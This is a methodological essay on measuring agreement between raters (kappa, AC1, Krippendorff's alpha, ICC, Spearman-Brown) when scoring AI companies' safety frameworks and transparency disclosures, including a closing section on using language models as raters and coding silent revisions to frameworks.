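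Which coefficient is better depends on how careless raters score. Gwet's model is reasonable if they toss a coin on the hard cases. But a careless rater of safety frameworks is more likely to skim the document, miss the relevant passage and write "unmet". If two raters did this for all 60 criteria, their AC1 would be 1. Their kappa would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero, so a reader could at least see that the scores contain no evidence of skill. Kappa is therefore the safer choice for frameworks. With only a few criteria met, though, the four counts in the table are more informative than either coefficient.

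### Partial credit for near misses

Most rubrics have more than two scores. Ordinary kappa counts every mismatch equally, so on SaferAI's scale a rater who gives 0% where a colleague gives 10% disagrees as much as one who gives 100%. Cohen (1968) dealt with this in *Weighted kappa*, which allows partial credit:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement ÷ expected weighted disagreement)

Each possible pair of scores has a weight that reflects how serious the mismatch is. The statistic is the average weight of the pairs that actually occurred, divided by the average weight of the pairs that chance would produce. Linear weights equal the distance between the two scores, so a gap of two steps counts twice as much as a gap of one. Quadratic weights square the distance, so a gap of two steps counts four times as much.

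Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but allows for any number of raters and for missing scores:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between scores that different raters gave to the same criterion. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two scores in the pool, regardless of criterion. For yes-or-no scores, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and with two raters alpha is then very close to kappa. Alpha is 0.61 for the weaker framework. For numerical scores, the distance is the squared difference. For ordered scores, the number of pooled scores that lie between the two is added to half the number at each end, and the total is squared.

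### Uneven scales

On SaferAI's scale, 0% and 10% are one step apart, and so are 25% and 50%. But if the distance is the squared difference in percentage points, a disagreement between the first two scores counts as 10² = 100 and one between the second two as 25² = 625, which is 6.25 times as much. Two raters who disagree about whether a company mentions a subject at all could therefore look far more reliable than two who disagree about whether its treatment is partial or moderate.

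Ordinal distances can reverse this. In a pool of 100 scores where 40 are 0%, 20 are 10%, 20 are 25% and 10 are 50%, the ordinal distance from 0% to 10% is 20 + 10 = 30, while the distance from 25% to 50% is only 10 + 5 = 15. Squaring these distances gives the first disagreement four times the weight of the second. Since companies' scores bunch at the low end, the ordinal version of alpha would give more weight to disagreements there.

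The right distance depends on what the scores are for. SaferAI averages percentages into a total, so a 25-point disagreement shifts that total 2.5 times as far as a 10-point one on the same criterion. Plain differences in percentage points match this use best, while squaring them exaggerates the larger disagreements. If a company wants to know whether its framework covers a subject, the step from 0% to 10% may matter most. An assessor should at least choose the distance before looking at the results.

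### Numerical scores and the ICC

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, suits numerical scores such as total percentages. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. An analysis of variance splits the variation into three parts: *I* for differences between the items, *R* for differences between strict and lenient raters, and *E* for everything else. There are four common versions, with *k* as the number of raters:

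| | One rater's score | Average of k raters |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | I ÷ (I + E) | I ÷ (I + E/k) |
| Absolute agreement | I ÷ (I + R + E) | I ÷ (I + (R + E)/k) |

A constant difference in strictness between raters does not affect consistency. Suppose one rater gives four frameworks 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and another gives them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The rankings are identical, and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for consistency is 1. The ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.77 because the second rater always scores 10 points lower. Consistency is enough if readers only want a ranking. They need absolute agreement if scores are converted to grades, for example if 35% earns a C and 25% earns a D.

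The versions for averages give higher values than those for single raters because individual errors partly cancel out. They apply only when the published score is an average. An assessor who tests two raters on a sample of criteria and then has one of them score the rest should report the single-rater version.

The ICC has a version of the prevalence problem, because it falls when the frameworks' true totals vary less, even if raters' errors stay the same size. If a rater's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and the true totals have a standard deviation of 16, the ICC for consistency is 256 ÷ (256 + 25), or 0.91. If the standard deviation of the true totals is 8 instead, the ICC is 64 ÷ (64 + 25), or 0.72. SaferAI's totals run only from 8% to 34%, so raters need to be more precise to reach the same ICC than they would if the companies differed more.

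The table below largely follows Caban's advice on which measure suits which scores.

| Raters and scores | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two raters, met or unmet | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more raters, met or unmet | Fleiss' kappa, a version for several raters |
| Two raters, ordered scale | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha |
| Three or more raters, ordered scale | Ordinal alpha |
| Two raters, numerical scores | ICC for absolute agreement |
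| Three or more raters, numerical scores | Alpha with squared differences |
| Some scores missing, or a varying number of raters | Alpha |

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index give letter grades and skip domains outside their expertise, so measuring their agreement would require the ordinal version of alpha. None of these measures would work on SaferAI's published scores, because its reviewers saw a colleague's score before forming their own.

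### One set of scores, several verdicts

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) includes all the scores from a small test of agreement, so anyone can try different measures on them. The paper is about software security, but the task resembles framework scoring because a person reads documents and scores each security control from 0 to 3 according to written anchors. Two assessors separately scored 15 controls in each of two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM, which gave 30 pairs of scores. Both worked from the same fixed version of each project and could use only the files on an agreed list.

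The assessors gave the same score 18 times. Eleven of the 12 disagreements were by one level. In the twelfth, over vulnerability scanning in KServe, one assessor gave 0 and the other gave 2.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 60.0% |
| Agreement within one level | 96.7% |
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.41 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.58 |
| Alpha, ordinal distances | 0.71 |
| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.73 |
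| ICC, absolute agreement, one rater | 0.73 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, average of two | 0.85 |

Huang and colleagues report the first two rows and the three kappas, and the other figures follow from their published scores. The same scores give results from 0.41 to 0.85, depending on the measure. Someone who wanted the rubric to look good could report only the quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.73, but Huang and colleagues report all three kappas and describe the agreement as "moderate to substantial".

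Unweighted kappa is a poor fit for an ordered scale, but the case for quadratic weights isn't strong here either. Under this framework, if a mandatory control for a core defence scores 0, the corresponding attack gets the highest feasibility rating, however good the other controls are. The difference between 0 and 1 can therefore matter more than the difference between 1 and 2. Six of the 12 disagreements were between 0 and 1, and one was between 0 and 2. Huang and colleagues argue that one-level disagreements are unlikely to change the results much, but this may be too optimistic when more than half of the disagreements involve a zero.

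The assessors tended to disagree when a project's documents described a practice but no file showed that anyone enforced it. Raters of safety frameworks have a similar difficulty with "may" and "will". If the evidence was still ambiguous after both assessors had rechecked it, they kept the lower score.

### How precise is the coefficient?

Two raters who match on 54 of 60 criteria might have matched on 50 or 57 of a different 60. A confidence interval shows how much the coefficient could vary for this reason. One way to calculate it is the bootstrap:

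1. Draw 60 criteria at random from the original 60, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate kappa for this new set, using both raters' original scores.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the 95% interval.

Confidence intervals for kappa are often wide. A standard large-sample formula gives about 0.65 to 0.95 for the stronger invented framework and 0.32 to 0.89 for the weaker one. The weaker framework's interval is nearly twice as wide because its kappa depends heavily on the few criteria that any rater judged to be met. Huang and colleagues report no intervals for their 30 pairs, but the same formula gives 0.16 to 0.66 for unweighted kappa.

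Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because both methods wrongly treat criteria scored from one document as independent. If one rater is strict about the word "may" and the company uses it throughout, the raters will disagree on many criteria for the same reason. One passage can also affect several scores, as xAI's weakened commitment to red-teaming did. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the assessors agreed on 11 of 15 controls for vLLM but only 7 of 15 for KServe. Two projects are too few to tell whether KServe's documents were harder to read or the difference was due to chance.

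Survey statisticians estimate the loss of information with 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of items per document and ρ is how strongly items in the same document resemble each other. With SaferAI's 65 criteria and a ρ of only 0.05, this is 1 + 64 × 0.05 = 4.2, so the 780 scores for twelve frameworks carry about as much information as 186 independent ones. The bootstrap can allow for this by drawing whole frameworks instead of single criteria. The result will be rough with only twelve frameworks, and the method can't work with one.

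The choice of raters is another source of uncertainty. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the usual methods allow for a different sample of items but not for a different sample of raters. Readers usually want to know how well two new raters would agree, but a confidence interval from these methods only indicates how well the same two raters would agree on other criteria. For Fleiss' kappa, software packages including SPSS also use a variance formula that is invalid for confidence intervals, according to Gwet's *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*.

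### How much agreement is enough?

Researchers often translate kappa into words with a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, agreement is poor below 0, slight from 0 to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80 and almost perfect from 0.81 to 1.

Landis and Koch called these bands "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 48% of 69 patients from New Orleans. Their unweighted kappas were about 0.21 and 0.30, both in the "fair" band.

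Labels such as "moderate" don't show which weights or statistic were used. On the scores from Huang and colleagues, agreement is "moderate" with linear weights and "substantial" with quadratic ones. Some researchers also apply the bands to AC1, a practice Vach and Gerke reject because AC1 is usually higher than kappa. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) calculated both for one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder. Kappa was 0.565, or "moderate", and AC1 was 0.757, or "substantial". Authors can also use a higher label than the bands give. Maurya and colleagues call an overall kappa of 0.238 "moderate", although it falls in the "fair" band.

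Krippendorff set a minimum alpha of 0.800 for conclusions that researchers can rely on and 0.667 for tentative ones. These thresholds come from content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories, a task closer to scoring frameworks than a neurologist's diagnosis is. They are still conventions, and they don't account for the consequences of a wrong score. The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* says that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

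Caban tries to link the thresholds to the consequences of a score, and calls it a category error to judge AI raters by Landis and Koch's bands. Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk, and 0.80 where a score determines whether a company may deploy a model or complies with a rule. By this standard, a safety framework's grade would need an alpha of at least 0.70 if it only informed the public and 0.80 if a regulator acted on it.

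It makes sense to require more agreement when more is at stake, but there is little justification for the figure of 0.70. Caban doesn't derive it for alpha. Where the paper proposes the same minimum for an ICC, it describes the number as a round figure set just above Krippendorff's lower threshold. Because of the prevalence problem, the amount of disagreement a fixed threshold allows also depends on how many criteria the raters find met. With 60 yes-or-no criteria, raters who each find half of them met can disagree on nine and still reach 0.70, while raters who each find 15% met can disagree on only four. The ordinal alpha of 0.71 from Huang and colleagues' scores just passes, but with 30 pairs of scores it could easily have fallen below 0.70.

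Caban's own survey fell short of the proposed thresholds on its main question, whether a paper's measure of agreement suited its design. Caban and three language models coded all 55 papers separately. Their alpha was 0.536 on this question, below even the threshold for exploratory work, and 0.834 on which measure a paper reported. Caban concluded that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable, incomplete or missing measure, but published this with the range that the four raters' codes produced, from 60.7% to 84.4%. In such cases, Caban advises keeping the threshold and accepting that nobody has defined the concept well enough for raters to score it reliably.

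## How far can one person's score be trusted?

Measuring agreement between raters requires at least two independent sets of scores, and some assessments have only one. At SaferAI, for instance, a single researcher gave the first score on each criterion and colleagues then reviewed it. A score produced this way may be good, but readers can't tell how much of it reflects the framework and how much reflects the rater.

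### What goes into a score

A simple model splits a score into four parts:

score = quality of the framework on the criterion + rater's severity + rater's reading of the criterion + noise

Severity is a rater's general tendency to mark low or high. Two raters who are equally strict on other criteria may still read one criterion differently. For example, one may give half credit for "we may consider external testing" while the other gives almost none. Noise covers everything else, such as a paragraph the rater missed or a choice the rater might have made differently on another day.

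Suppose a framework deserves 60% on some criterion. A strict rater takes off 10 points, reads the criterion narrowly and takes off another 5, then misreads a sentence in the company's favour and adds 5 back. The result is 50%. A framework that deserves 45% also gets 50% from a rater who is 5 points too generous. To separate the parts, someone has to repeat the scoring, and what they learn depends on who repeats it:

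| Who scores what | What becomes visible |
|---|---|
| One rater, once | None of the parts |
| One rater, twice, without seeing the first scores | Noise |
| Two raters, one framework | The difference in their severity |
| Two raters, several frameworks | The differences in their severity and in how they read each criterion |

Repeated scoring by one person cannot show how strict that person is or how their reading of the criteria affects the scores. Comparing two raters shows only how they differ from each other, so if both are 10 points too strict, their scores will match and the error will go unnoticed.

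The hidden parts of the error also distort a total the most. Suppose noise has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points on each criterion. Most of it cancels across 65 equally weighted criteria, so the total has a standard deviation of 15 ÷ √65, or about 1.9 points. But a rater who is 5 points too strict on every criterion lowers the total by the full 5 points.

A scorer's overall harshness does little harm to a ranking if the same person scores every company, but it can distort other comparisons, such as those between dimensions with different scorers. At SaferAI, governance had a different first scorer from the other three dimensions. The best governance scores were much higher than the best scores in those dimensions, and Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries. A more generous governance scorer would have produced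 a similar gap. The reviewers checked for consistency between companies, which might not reveal a difference between dimensions. But the median governance score was an unremarkable 20%, so any extra generosity was probably small.

These differences can be large even among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers about mental health from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Rater A's scores averaged 4.19 and Rater C's averaged 3.64, so C was about half a point stricter overall. On one criterion, whether the answer made the limits of AI clear, the gap was 1.69 points. More than a point of that came from how they read the criterion. C gave a high mark only if the answer stated that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360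 answers a 2 on this criterion. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help.

C was strict on some criteria but gave the highest scores of the three on the two about harm. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw more danger in the answers, but they also describe 5 as the best score on every criterion, which would mean that C saw less. Either way, a single correction for strictness would not bring C's scores into line with A's.

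### First impressions, long sessions and famous names

Some errors don't fit neatly into the four parts because they depend on what else the rater has read or knows.

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of a document influences their scores on criteria that should be judged separately. The psychiatrists' scores for the severity of potential harm and for its likelihood correlated at 0.914, which suggests that they hardly distinguished the two. But an answer that could do serious harm may also be more likely to do some, so this correlation alone doesn't prove a halo effect. Better evidence is the correlation between scores for empathy and for clarity about the limits of AI, which was 0.40 for Rater A, 0.90 for Rater B and 0.05 for Rater C. All three read the same answers, so the differences must come from the raters.

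A rater's overall impression of a safety framework could easily influence the scores on individual criteria. A rater impressed by a long, well-organised framework may give it 50% instead of 25% on criteria it barely covers. Many of the 65 scores would then repeat one opinion while looking like separate findings. A rater can reduce the effect by scoring every company on one criterion before starting the next, which makes it harder to carry over an impression of any one company.

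Drift is a gradual change in a rater's standards. The researcher who scored three of SaferAI's dimensions gave 540 initial scores, and few people could apply the word "moderate" the same way 540 times. If a rater worked through twelve frameworks one at a time and became stricter by half a percentage point with each, the last would score 5.5 points lower than if it had been scored first. In SaferAI's ranking, only 5 points separate fourth place from ninth. A rater can check for drift by scoring the first framework again at the end without looking at the old scores, and can limit its effect by scoring the companies in a different random order for each criterion.

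The scoring standard can also change during an assessment. When companies updated their frameworks during SaferAI's assessment, it rescored the affected criteria and rechecked the other companies' scores, which is a sensible precaution.

A rater usually also knows which company wrote the framework. Someone who remembers that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card may give xAI's promise to publish test results less credit than the same promise from a company they trust. The lower score might predict xAI's behavior well, but it is a poor measure of what the framework says.

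Researchers in other fields often hide the author's name from raters. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked diabetes specialists to score answers to patients' questions without telling them whether an AI or another specialist had written each one. The specialists also guessed who had written each answer, so the researchers could compare scores by who the raters thought the author was.

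Hiding the name would be harder with safety frameworks, because anyone who works in the field will recognise OpenAI's "Preparedness Framework" from its vocabulary, even with the company's name removed. An assessor could still give a second rater short passages without names or distinctive terms, ask for a score and a guess at the company, and check whether the scores differ when the guess is right.

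### What happened when two people scored AI companies

The best evidence on human raters of AI companies comes from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which scored ten companies on what they disclose about their models. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals how much computing power it used for training. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 85.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final score.

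The later editions used the same procedure. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored fourteen developers, with 85.3% agreement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen, with 89.4% agreement. Neither edition gives a kappa alongside these figures.

Raters found it harder to agree in a closely related study. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the US government, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the authors separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), which the paper calls "substantial agreement".

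The paper gives no kappa with this figure, but a reader can estimate one. The final scores awarded about 53% of the available points. If both raters had also awarded about 53% before their discussions, then

expected agreement = 0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.50

κ = (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

The estimated kappa of 0.51 isn't very sensitive to the assumption, since it would fall only to about 0.46 if both raters had awarded 65% of the points. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.51 is "moderate". A kappa of 0.756 would be "substantial", but the 0.756 figure isn't a kappa.

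The same method gives 0.68 for the 2023 index, close to the published 0.67, so it seems reasonable to use it for the other two editions. For 2025, the appropriate figure is the average score before companies responded, which was about 31%.

| Assessment | Scores | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| Transparency index, 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | about 0.70 |
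| Transparency index, 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | about 0.75 |
| White House commitments | 480 | 117 | 75.6% | about 0.51 |

When two raters disagree on a yes-or-no indicator, the final score must match one of them and overturn the other. The 117 disagreements in the White House study therefore overturned 117 scores, or about 58 per rater. If either rater had worked alone, on average about one score in eight would have differed from the team's final score. For the 2023 index, it would have been about one in fourteen.

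Much of the gap between the two projects probably comes from the wording of the indicators. The index team wrote its own definitions, while Wang and colleagues took each indicator word for word from the commitments. One of these indicators is whether a company protects children. Meta received the point for its work with child-protection organisations, but encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse, so a rater could defend either score. Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement, along with differences in how much detail companies publish. They also refined their scoring criteria as disagreements came up, so the 75.6% may not reflect how well two people would agree under the finished rubric.

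Agreement on the index improved in 2025, but it is hard to say why. The team had replaced most of the indicators and left only nine unchanged. Some of the new ones are much more precise. For example, the old edition gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, while the new one requires a list of the capabilities the company specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. Practice may also have improved agreement.

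In all of these projects, the raters belonged to the research team. People who have spent months discussing what an indicator means will probably agree more often than two strangers with only the written rubric. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in the 2024 edition that future editions might use outside scorers to make the results more reproducible, but the 2025 scorers were again team members.

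### Disputed scores and close rankings

The 117 disputed scores in the White House study average about seven of the 30 indicators per company. Each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%, so one indicator separated each company from the next.

If the team had settled its disagreements by coin toss, a company's total would have had a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, and the gap between two companies would have had one of about 6.4. The team discussed them instead, which was surely more reliable. Still, the order of the top four companies depends on how the team resolved a few close calls. The 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple, in last place, is too large to be explained by those decisions.

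Raw agreement also doesn't show whether one author was consistently stricter than the other. It would be 75.6% whether one author had been stricter in all 117 disagreements or each had been stricter in about half. In the first case, their average scores for the companies would have differed by 24 points, which would point to a difference in severity. In the second, the averages would have been nearly equal, which would point to noise or different readings.

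### Why middling work is hard to score

Raters often agree about excellent and terrible work and disagree about the rest. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) had four physics instructors give ten handwritten exam answers scores out of 18. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.88 for all ten answers and 0.92 for the seven best and worst, but only 0.28 for those in the middle.

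The instructors' published totals suggest that the three answers in the middle group were hard to tell apart because their averages were close (11.5, 13.5 and 14.25), not because the instructors' judgement collapsed. The standard deviation between instructors marking the same answer was about 2.1 points in this group and 1.7 in the other, and even ordinary disagreement was enough to obscure such small differences. The instructors' own averages across the three answers ranged from 10.7 to 14.7, a wider spread than that between the answers themselves, so a student's score could depend more on who marked the answer than on which of the three it was.

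The totals also clarify what the ICCs mean. Tang and colleagues describe them as the reliability of the average score from all the raters. Recalculating from the totals gives 0.88 and 0.28 for a single instructor, and about 0.97 and 0.61 for the average of all four, so averaging improves reliability considerably even in the difficult group.

Guo and colleagues' results show the same effect with more data. A single specialist's overall scores had an ICC of 0.272 across all 288 answers. Much of that agreement came from the AI's answers scoring higher on average than the specialists' answers (4.37 against 3.58). The ICC was only 0.154 among the AI's answers and 0.045 among the specialists' answers, so the raters hardly agreed on which of their colleagues' answers were better.

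Six of the twelve companies' safety frameworks scored between 16% and 21% on SaferAI's rubric. A single rater can probably rank Anthropic's and Cohere's frameworks correctly, but the order of those six is much less certain.

A more detailed rubric may help. In a second round, the instructors replaced their general descriptions of each skill with a checklist that gave points for particular steps in the solution, and the ICC for middling answers was 0.89. The checklist may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the instructors were scoring ten new answers and had more practice by then. The steps in a physics problem are also easier to list than the features of a good plan for halting AI development.

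### How many raters are enough?

If one rater isn't reliable enough, an assessor can average several. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps. It follows from the ICC formulas for one rater and for an average of *k* raters. With *T* for real differences in quality and *E* for all error, which must be independent between raters, these are

r = T ÷ (T + E)

reliability of the average = T ÷ (T + E/k)

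Dividing the top and bottom by T + E replaces *T* with *r* and *E* with 1 − *r*. Multiplying both by *k* then gives

reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the diabetes specialists, r was 0.272. The predicted value for the average of three raters is 0.816 ÷ 1.544, or 0.529, which is also the figure Guo and colleagues report. The two match because the usual formula for the ICC of an average is algebraically the same as the one used for the prediction, so the match doesn't confirm the prediction. Testing it would require a second panel of three.

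The formula can also be turned round to find how many raters a target requires:

k = target × (1 − r) ÷ (r × (1 − target))

The specialists would need 11 raters to reach a reliability of 0.80, given their r of 0.272 (0.80 × 0.728 ÷ (0.272 × 0.20) = 10.7, rounded up). The 95% confidence interval for r is 0.193 to 0.342, which gives a range of 8 to 17 raters. For clinical accuracy, where r was only 0.087, it would take 42.

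| Reliability of one rater | Average of two | Average of three | Average of four | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 2 |

Each additional rater adds less than the one before. Improving the rubric can be cheaper than hiring more raters, since raising r from 0.27 to 0.50 would reduce the number needed by seven.

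Medical researchers have long recommended using more than one rater for this kind of scoring. AGREE II is a tool for judging the quality of clinical guidelines, with 23 items on a seven-point scale. Its manual recommends at least two appraisers for each guideline and preferably four. If one appraiser's score had a reliability of 0.50, the combined score would have a reliability of 0.67 with two appraisers and 0.80 with four. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, expects at least two people to judge each trial's risk of bias independently and to have a way of settling disagreements.

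Raters have continued to disagree despite experience. Hartling and colleagues (2009), in *Risk of bias versus quality assessment of randomised controlled trials*, found kappas from 0.13 to 0.74 for different parts of Cochrane's tool. Cochrane later revised it, but Minozzi and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2) showed low interrater reliability and challenges in its application*, found agreement of only 0.16 among four raters on the overall judgement. These raters had detailed official guidance and were assessing published trials. Someone who scores safety frameworks alone, with a newer rubric, has little reason to expect more reliable scores.

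Jafari and colleagues object to averaging itself. Their psychiatrists disagreed because they held different views of good care, and on this view more raters would not solve the problem. This is partly right. If an assessor draws raters at random from a wide pool of experts, their average becomes stable as the panel grows, even when the disagreements are systematic. But it approaches the average opinion in that pool, which may be a standard that no expert holds. When Rater A gives an answer 4 for being clear about its limits and Rater C gives it 2, the average of 3 fits neither rater's rule.

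The same could happen if half the raters gave no credit for "may" and the other half gave 50%. An average of 25% would hide a disagreement that the rubric's designers could settle by writing a rule. Adding raters is the right remedy for noise and differences in severity, but a consistent split over one criterion usually means somebody needs to decide what the criterion is for.

### Can review replace a second scorer?

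Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might disagree with some of their scores. Their two safeguards are having colleagues review the scores and publishing the reasons for them.

Colleagues who review a rater's scores are good at finding inconsistencies. A reviewer who reads twelve scores on one criterion side by side will notice if two companies made the same promise and received different marks. Reviewers can also catch errors like the one in the physics study, where one of the instructors' totals is 20 out of a possible 18. Independent scoring doesn't prevent such errors. The White House study had two scorers, but it gives the average for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another.

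But a reviewer checks whether an existing score is defensible, while a second scorer has to choose one. Both 25% and 50% were defensible for xAI's risk tolerance, so a fair-minded reviewer could have approved either. If the first scorer is consistently a little strict, each score may pass review on its own and the total will still be too low. A reviewer may also miss a relevant passage for the same reason the first scorer did, especially if they check the quotation instead of rereading the framework.

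Publishing the reasons for each score lets outsiders find errors, and the companies being scored are the most likely to look. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues sent each of ten companies its scores with the sources and justifications. Eight challenged specific scores, about 70 in all, and their totals rose by an average of 1.25 points, a net gain of ten. Before any company saw the scores, using a second scorer had already revealed 148 disagreements. Some arose because one researcher had overlooked relevant information, an error that a lone scorer would have left for others to find.

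Companies also have little reason to point out that a score is too high, so their corrections tend to raise scores. In 2025, totals rose by an average of 9.71 points after companies responded. Companies could clarify or update their disclosures at that stage, so the first scores weren't necessarily wrong.

Neither safeguard measures reliability. Agreement after review would be close to 100% even if the researchers' first scores had differed widely, because they kept revising until they agreed. A written reason shows how a rater reached 50%, but another careful rater might have given an equally good reason for 25%. To find out how often this happens, someone has to score the frameworks again without seeing the first scores. Rescoring two of SaferAI's twelve frameworks would give 130 pairs of scores, enough for a rough estimate.

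The transparency index shows that researchers can score separately, discuss their disagreements, publish their reasons and invite the companies to respond, all in the same assessment.

### Ties to the companies

One person's scores also can't reveal error caused by that person's connection with a company. SaferAI helped write G42's framework and then scored it. The disclosure is a single sentence and doesn't specify whether the people who helped G42 also took part in the scoring.

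G42 finished only three points ahead of Meta. A rater would have added those three points by being one step too generous, giving 50% instead of 25%, on criteria worth 12% of the total. G42's position also depends heavily on governance, where it scored 38%, second only to Anthropic. It would have come fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind, on the average of the other three dimensions. One researcher gave all the initial scores for governance.

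G42 may deserve its place, since an organisation that specialises in risk management should be able to help a company write a better framework, and it could draw on well-tested models for governance. But a real improvement and a favourable reading would produce the same score, so readers can't tell from the disclosure how large the problem is. It would help to have someone with no connection to SaferAI score G42, ideally along with two or three other companies. If that person was stricter only with G42, favouritism would be a plausible explanation, although they might also be less familiar with the concepts G42 had borrowed from SaferAI.

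Ties can also arise during a project. In October 2025, one author of the 2025 transparency index started a job at Google, which the index scores. Wan and colleagues state that the team had finalised every score by then and that a colleague independently reviewed the author's contributions. This disclosure is more informative than SaferAI's because it explains what the team did about the tie. Giving the date when a rater began discussing a job would be better still, since loyalties may shift before the job starts.

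With a panel, the organisers can leave out a rater who has ties to a company and check whether that company's score changes. The Future of Life Institute could do this with its seven reviewers. An assessment with only one scorer cannot be checked this way because there are no other scores.

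## Can a language model act as a rater?

A language model is the cheapest way for a lone assessor to get a second set of scores. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) had three language models score the public documentation of 50 AI systems for less than $3 in total. For each topic, such as resistance to jailbreaks, a search tool collected passages, each model labelled the coverage "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent", and the majority label became the score. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scores, so readers can't tell how often the majority was wrong. "Absent" is especially hard to interpret, because the company may have published nothing on the topic or the search may have missed what it did publish.

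The most detailed evidence on safety frameworks comes from Zhu's *Silent Revision*, in which a Claude model helped to code the changes between versions.

### What counts as a silent change

Zhu asked how much a reader can learn about a revision from the company's own account of it, such as a changelog or an announcement post. The study covers twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. A commitment is any statement that the company will, intends to or may do something. For each commitment in the earlier version, the coding records whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of recommendations. Together with the commitments new to the later versions, this gave 710 rows.

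Under the codebook, a change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, for instance, but dropping one from a list that begins with "for example" is not.

Each material change then gets an announcement code:

| Code | What the company's account tells the reader | Example |
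|---|---|---|
| Announced | That this commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta's changelog gives the old measure for high-risk models, "Do not release", and the new one, "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partially announced | Which commitment or group of commitments changed, but not how | Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve, and its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" |
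| Silent | Nothing about this change | OpenAI replaced a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a discretionary clause, and its changelog doesn't mention it |

xAI published no account of its four revisions, which leaves eight pairs with 392 material changes. Under a strict reading, which counts partial announcements as silent, 252 of these changes (64%) were silent. Under a lenient reading, which counts only complete silence, the figure is 118 (30%). The 95% confidence intervals are 59% to 69% and 26% to 35%.

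Across all twelve pairs, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The codebook counts a change that both weakens and strengthens a commitment as a weakening, but the share is still 70% without those cases. Companies also seemed more likely to be silent about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Under the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

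### From the first pass to the final codes

For the first pass, the Claude model received both versions, a list of candidate sentences, the company's account and the codebook. Each row had to quote the exact text on which its code was based. Zhu checked every quotation against the documents, which catches invented text but not misreadings of real text.

Zhu then examined 244 rows individually and changed 56 announcement codes, 46 of them from silent to partially announced. A spot check of 45 of the other 466 rows led to one change, so Zhu accepted the rest. That result suggests an error rate of about 2%, but several of the accepted rows changed later, including the Microsoft example in the table, which Zhu had accepted as fully announced.

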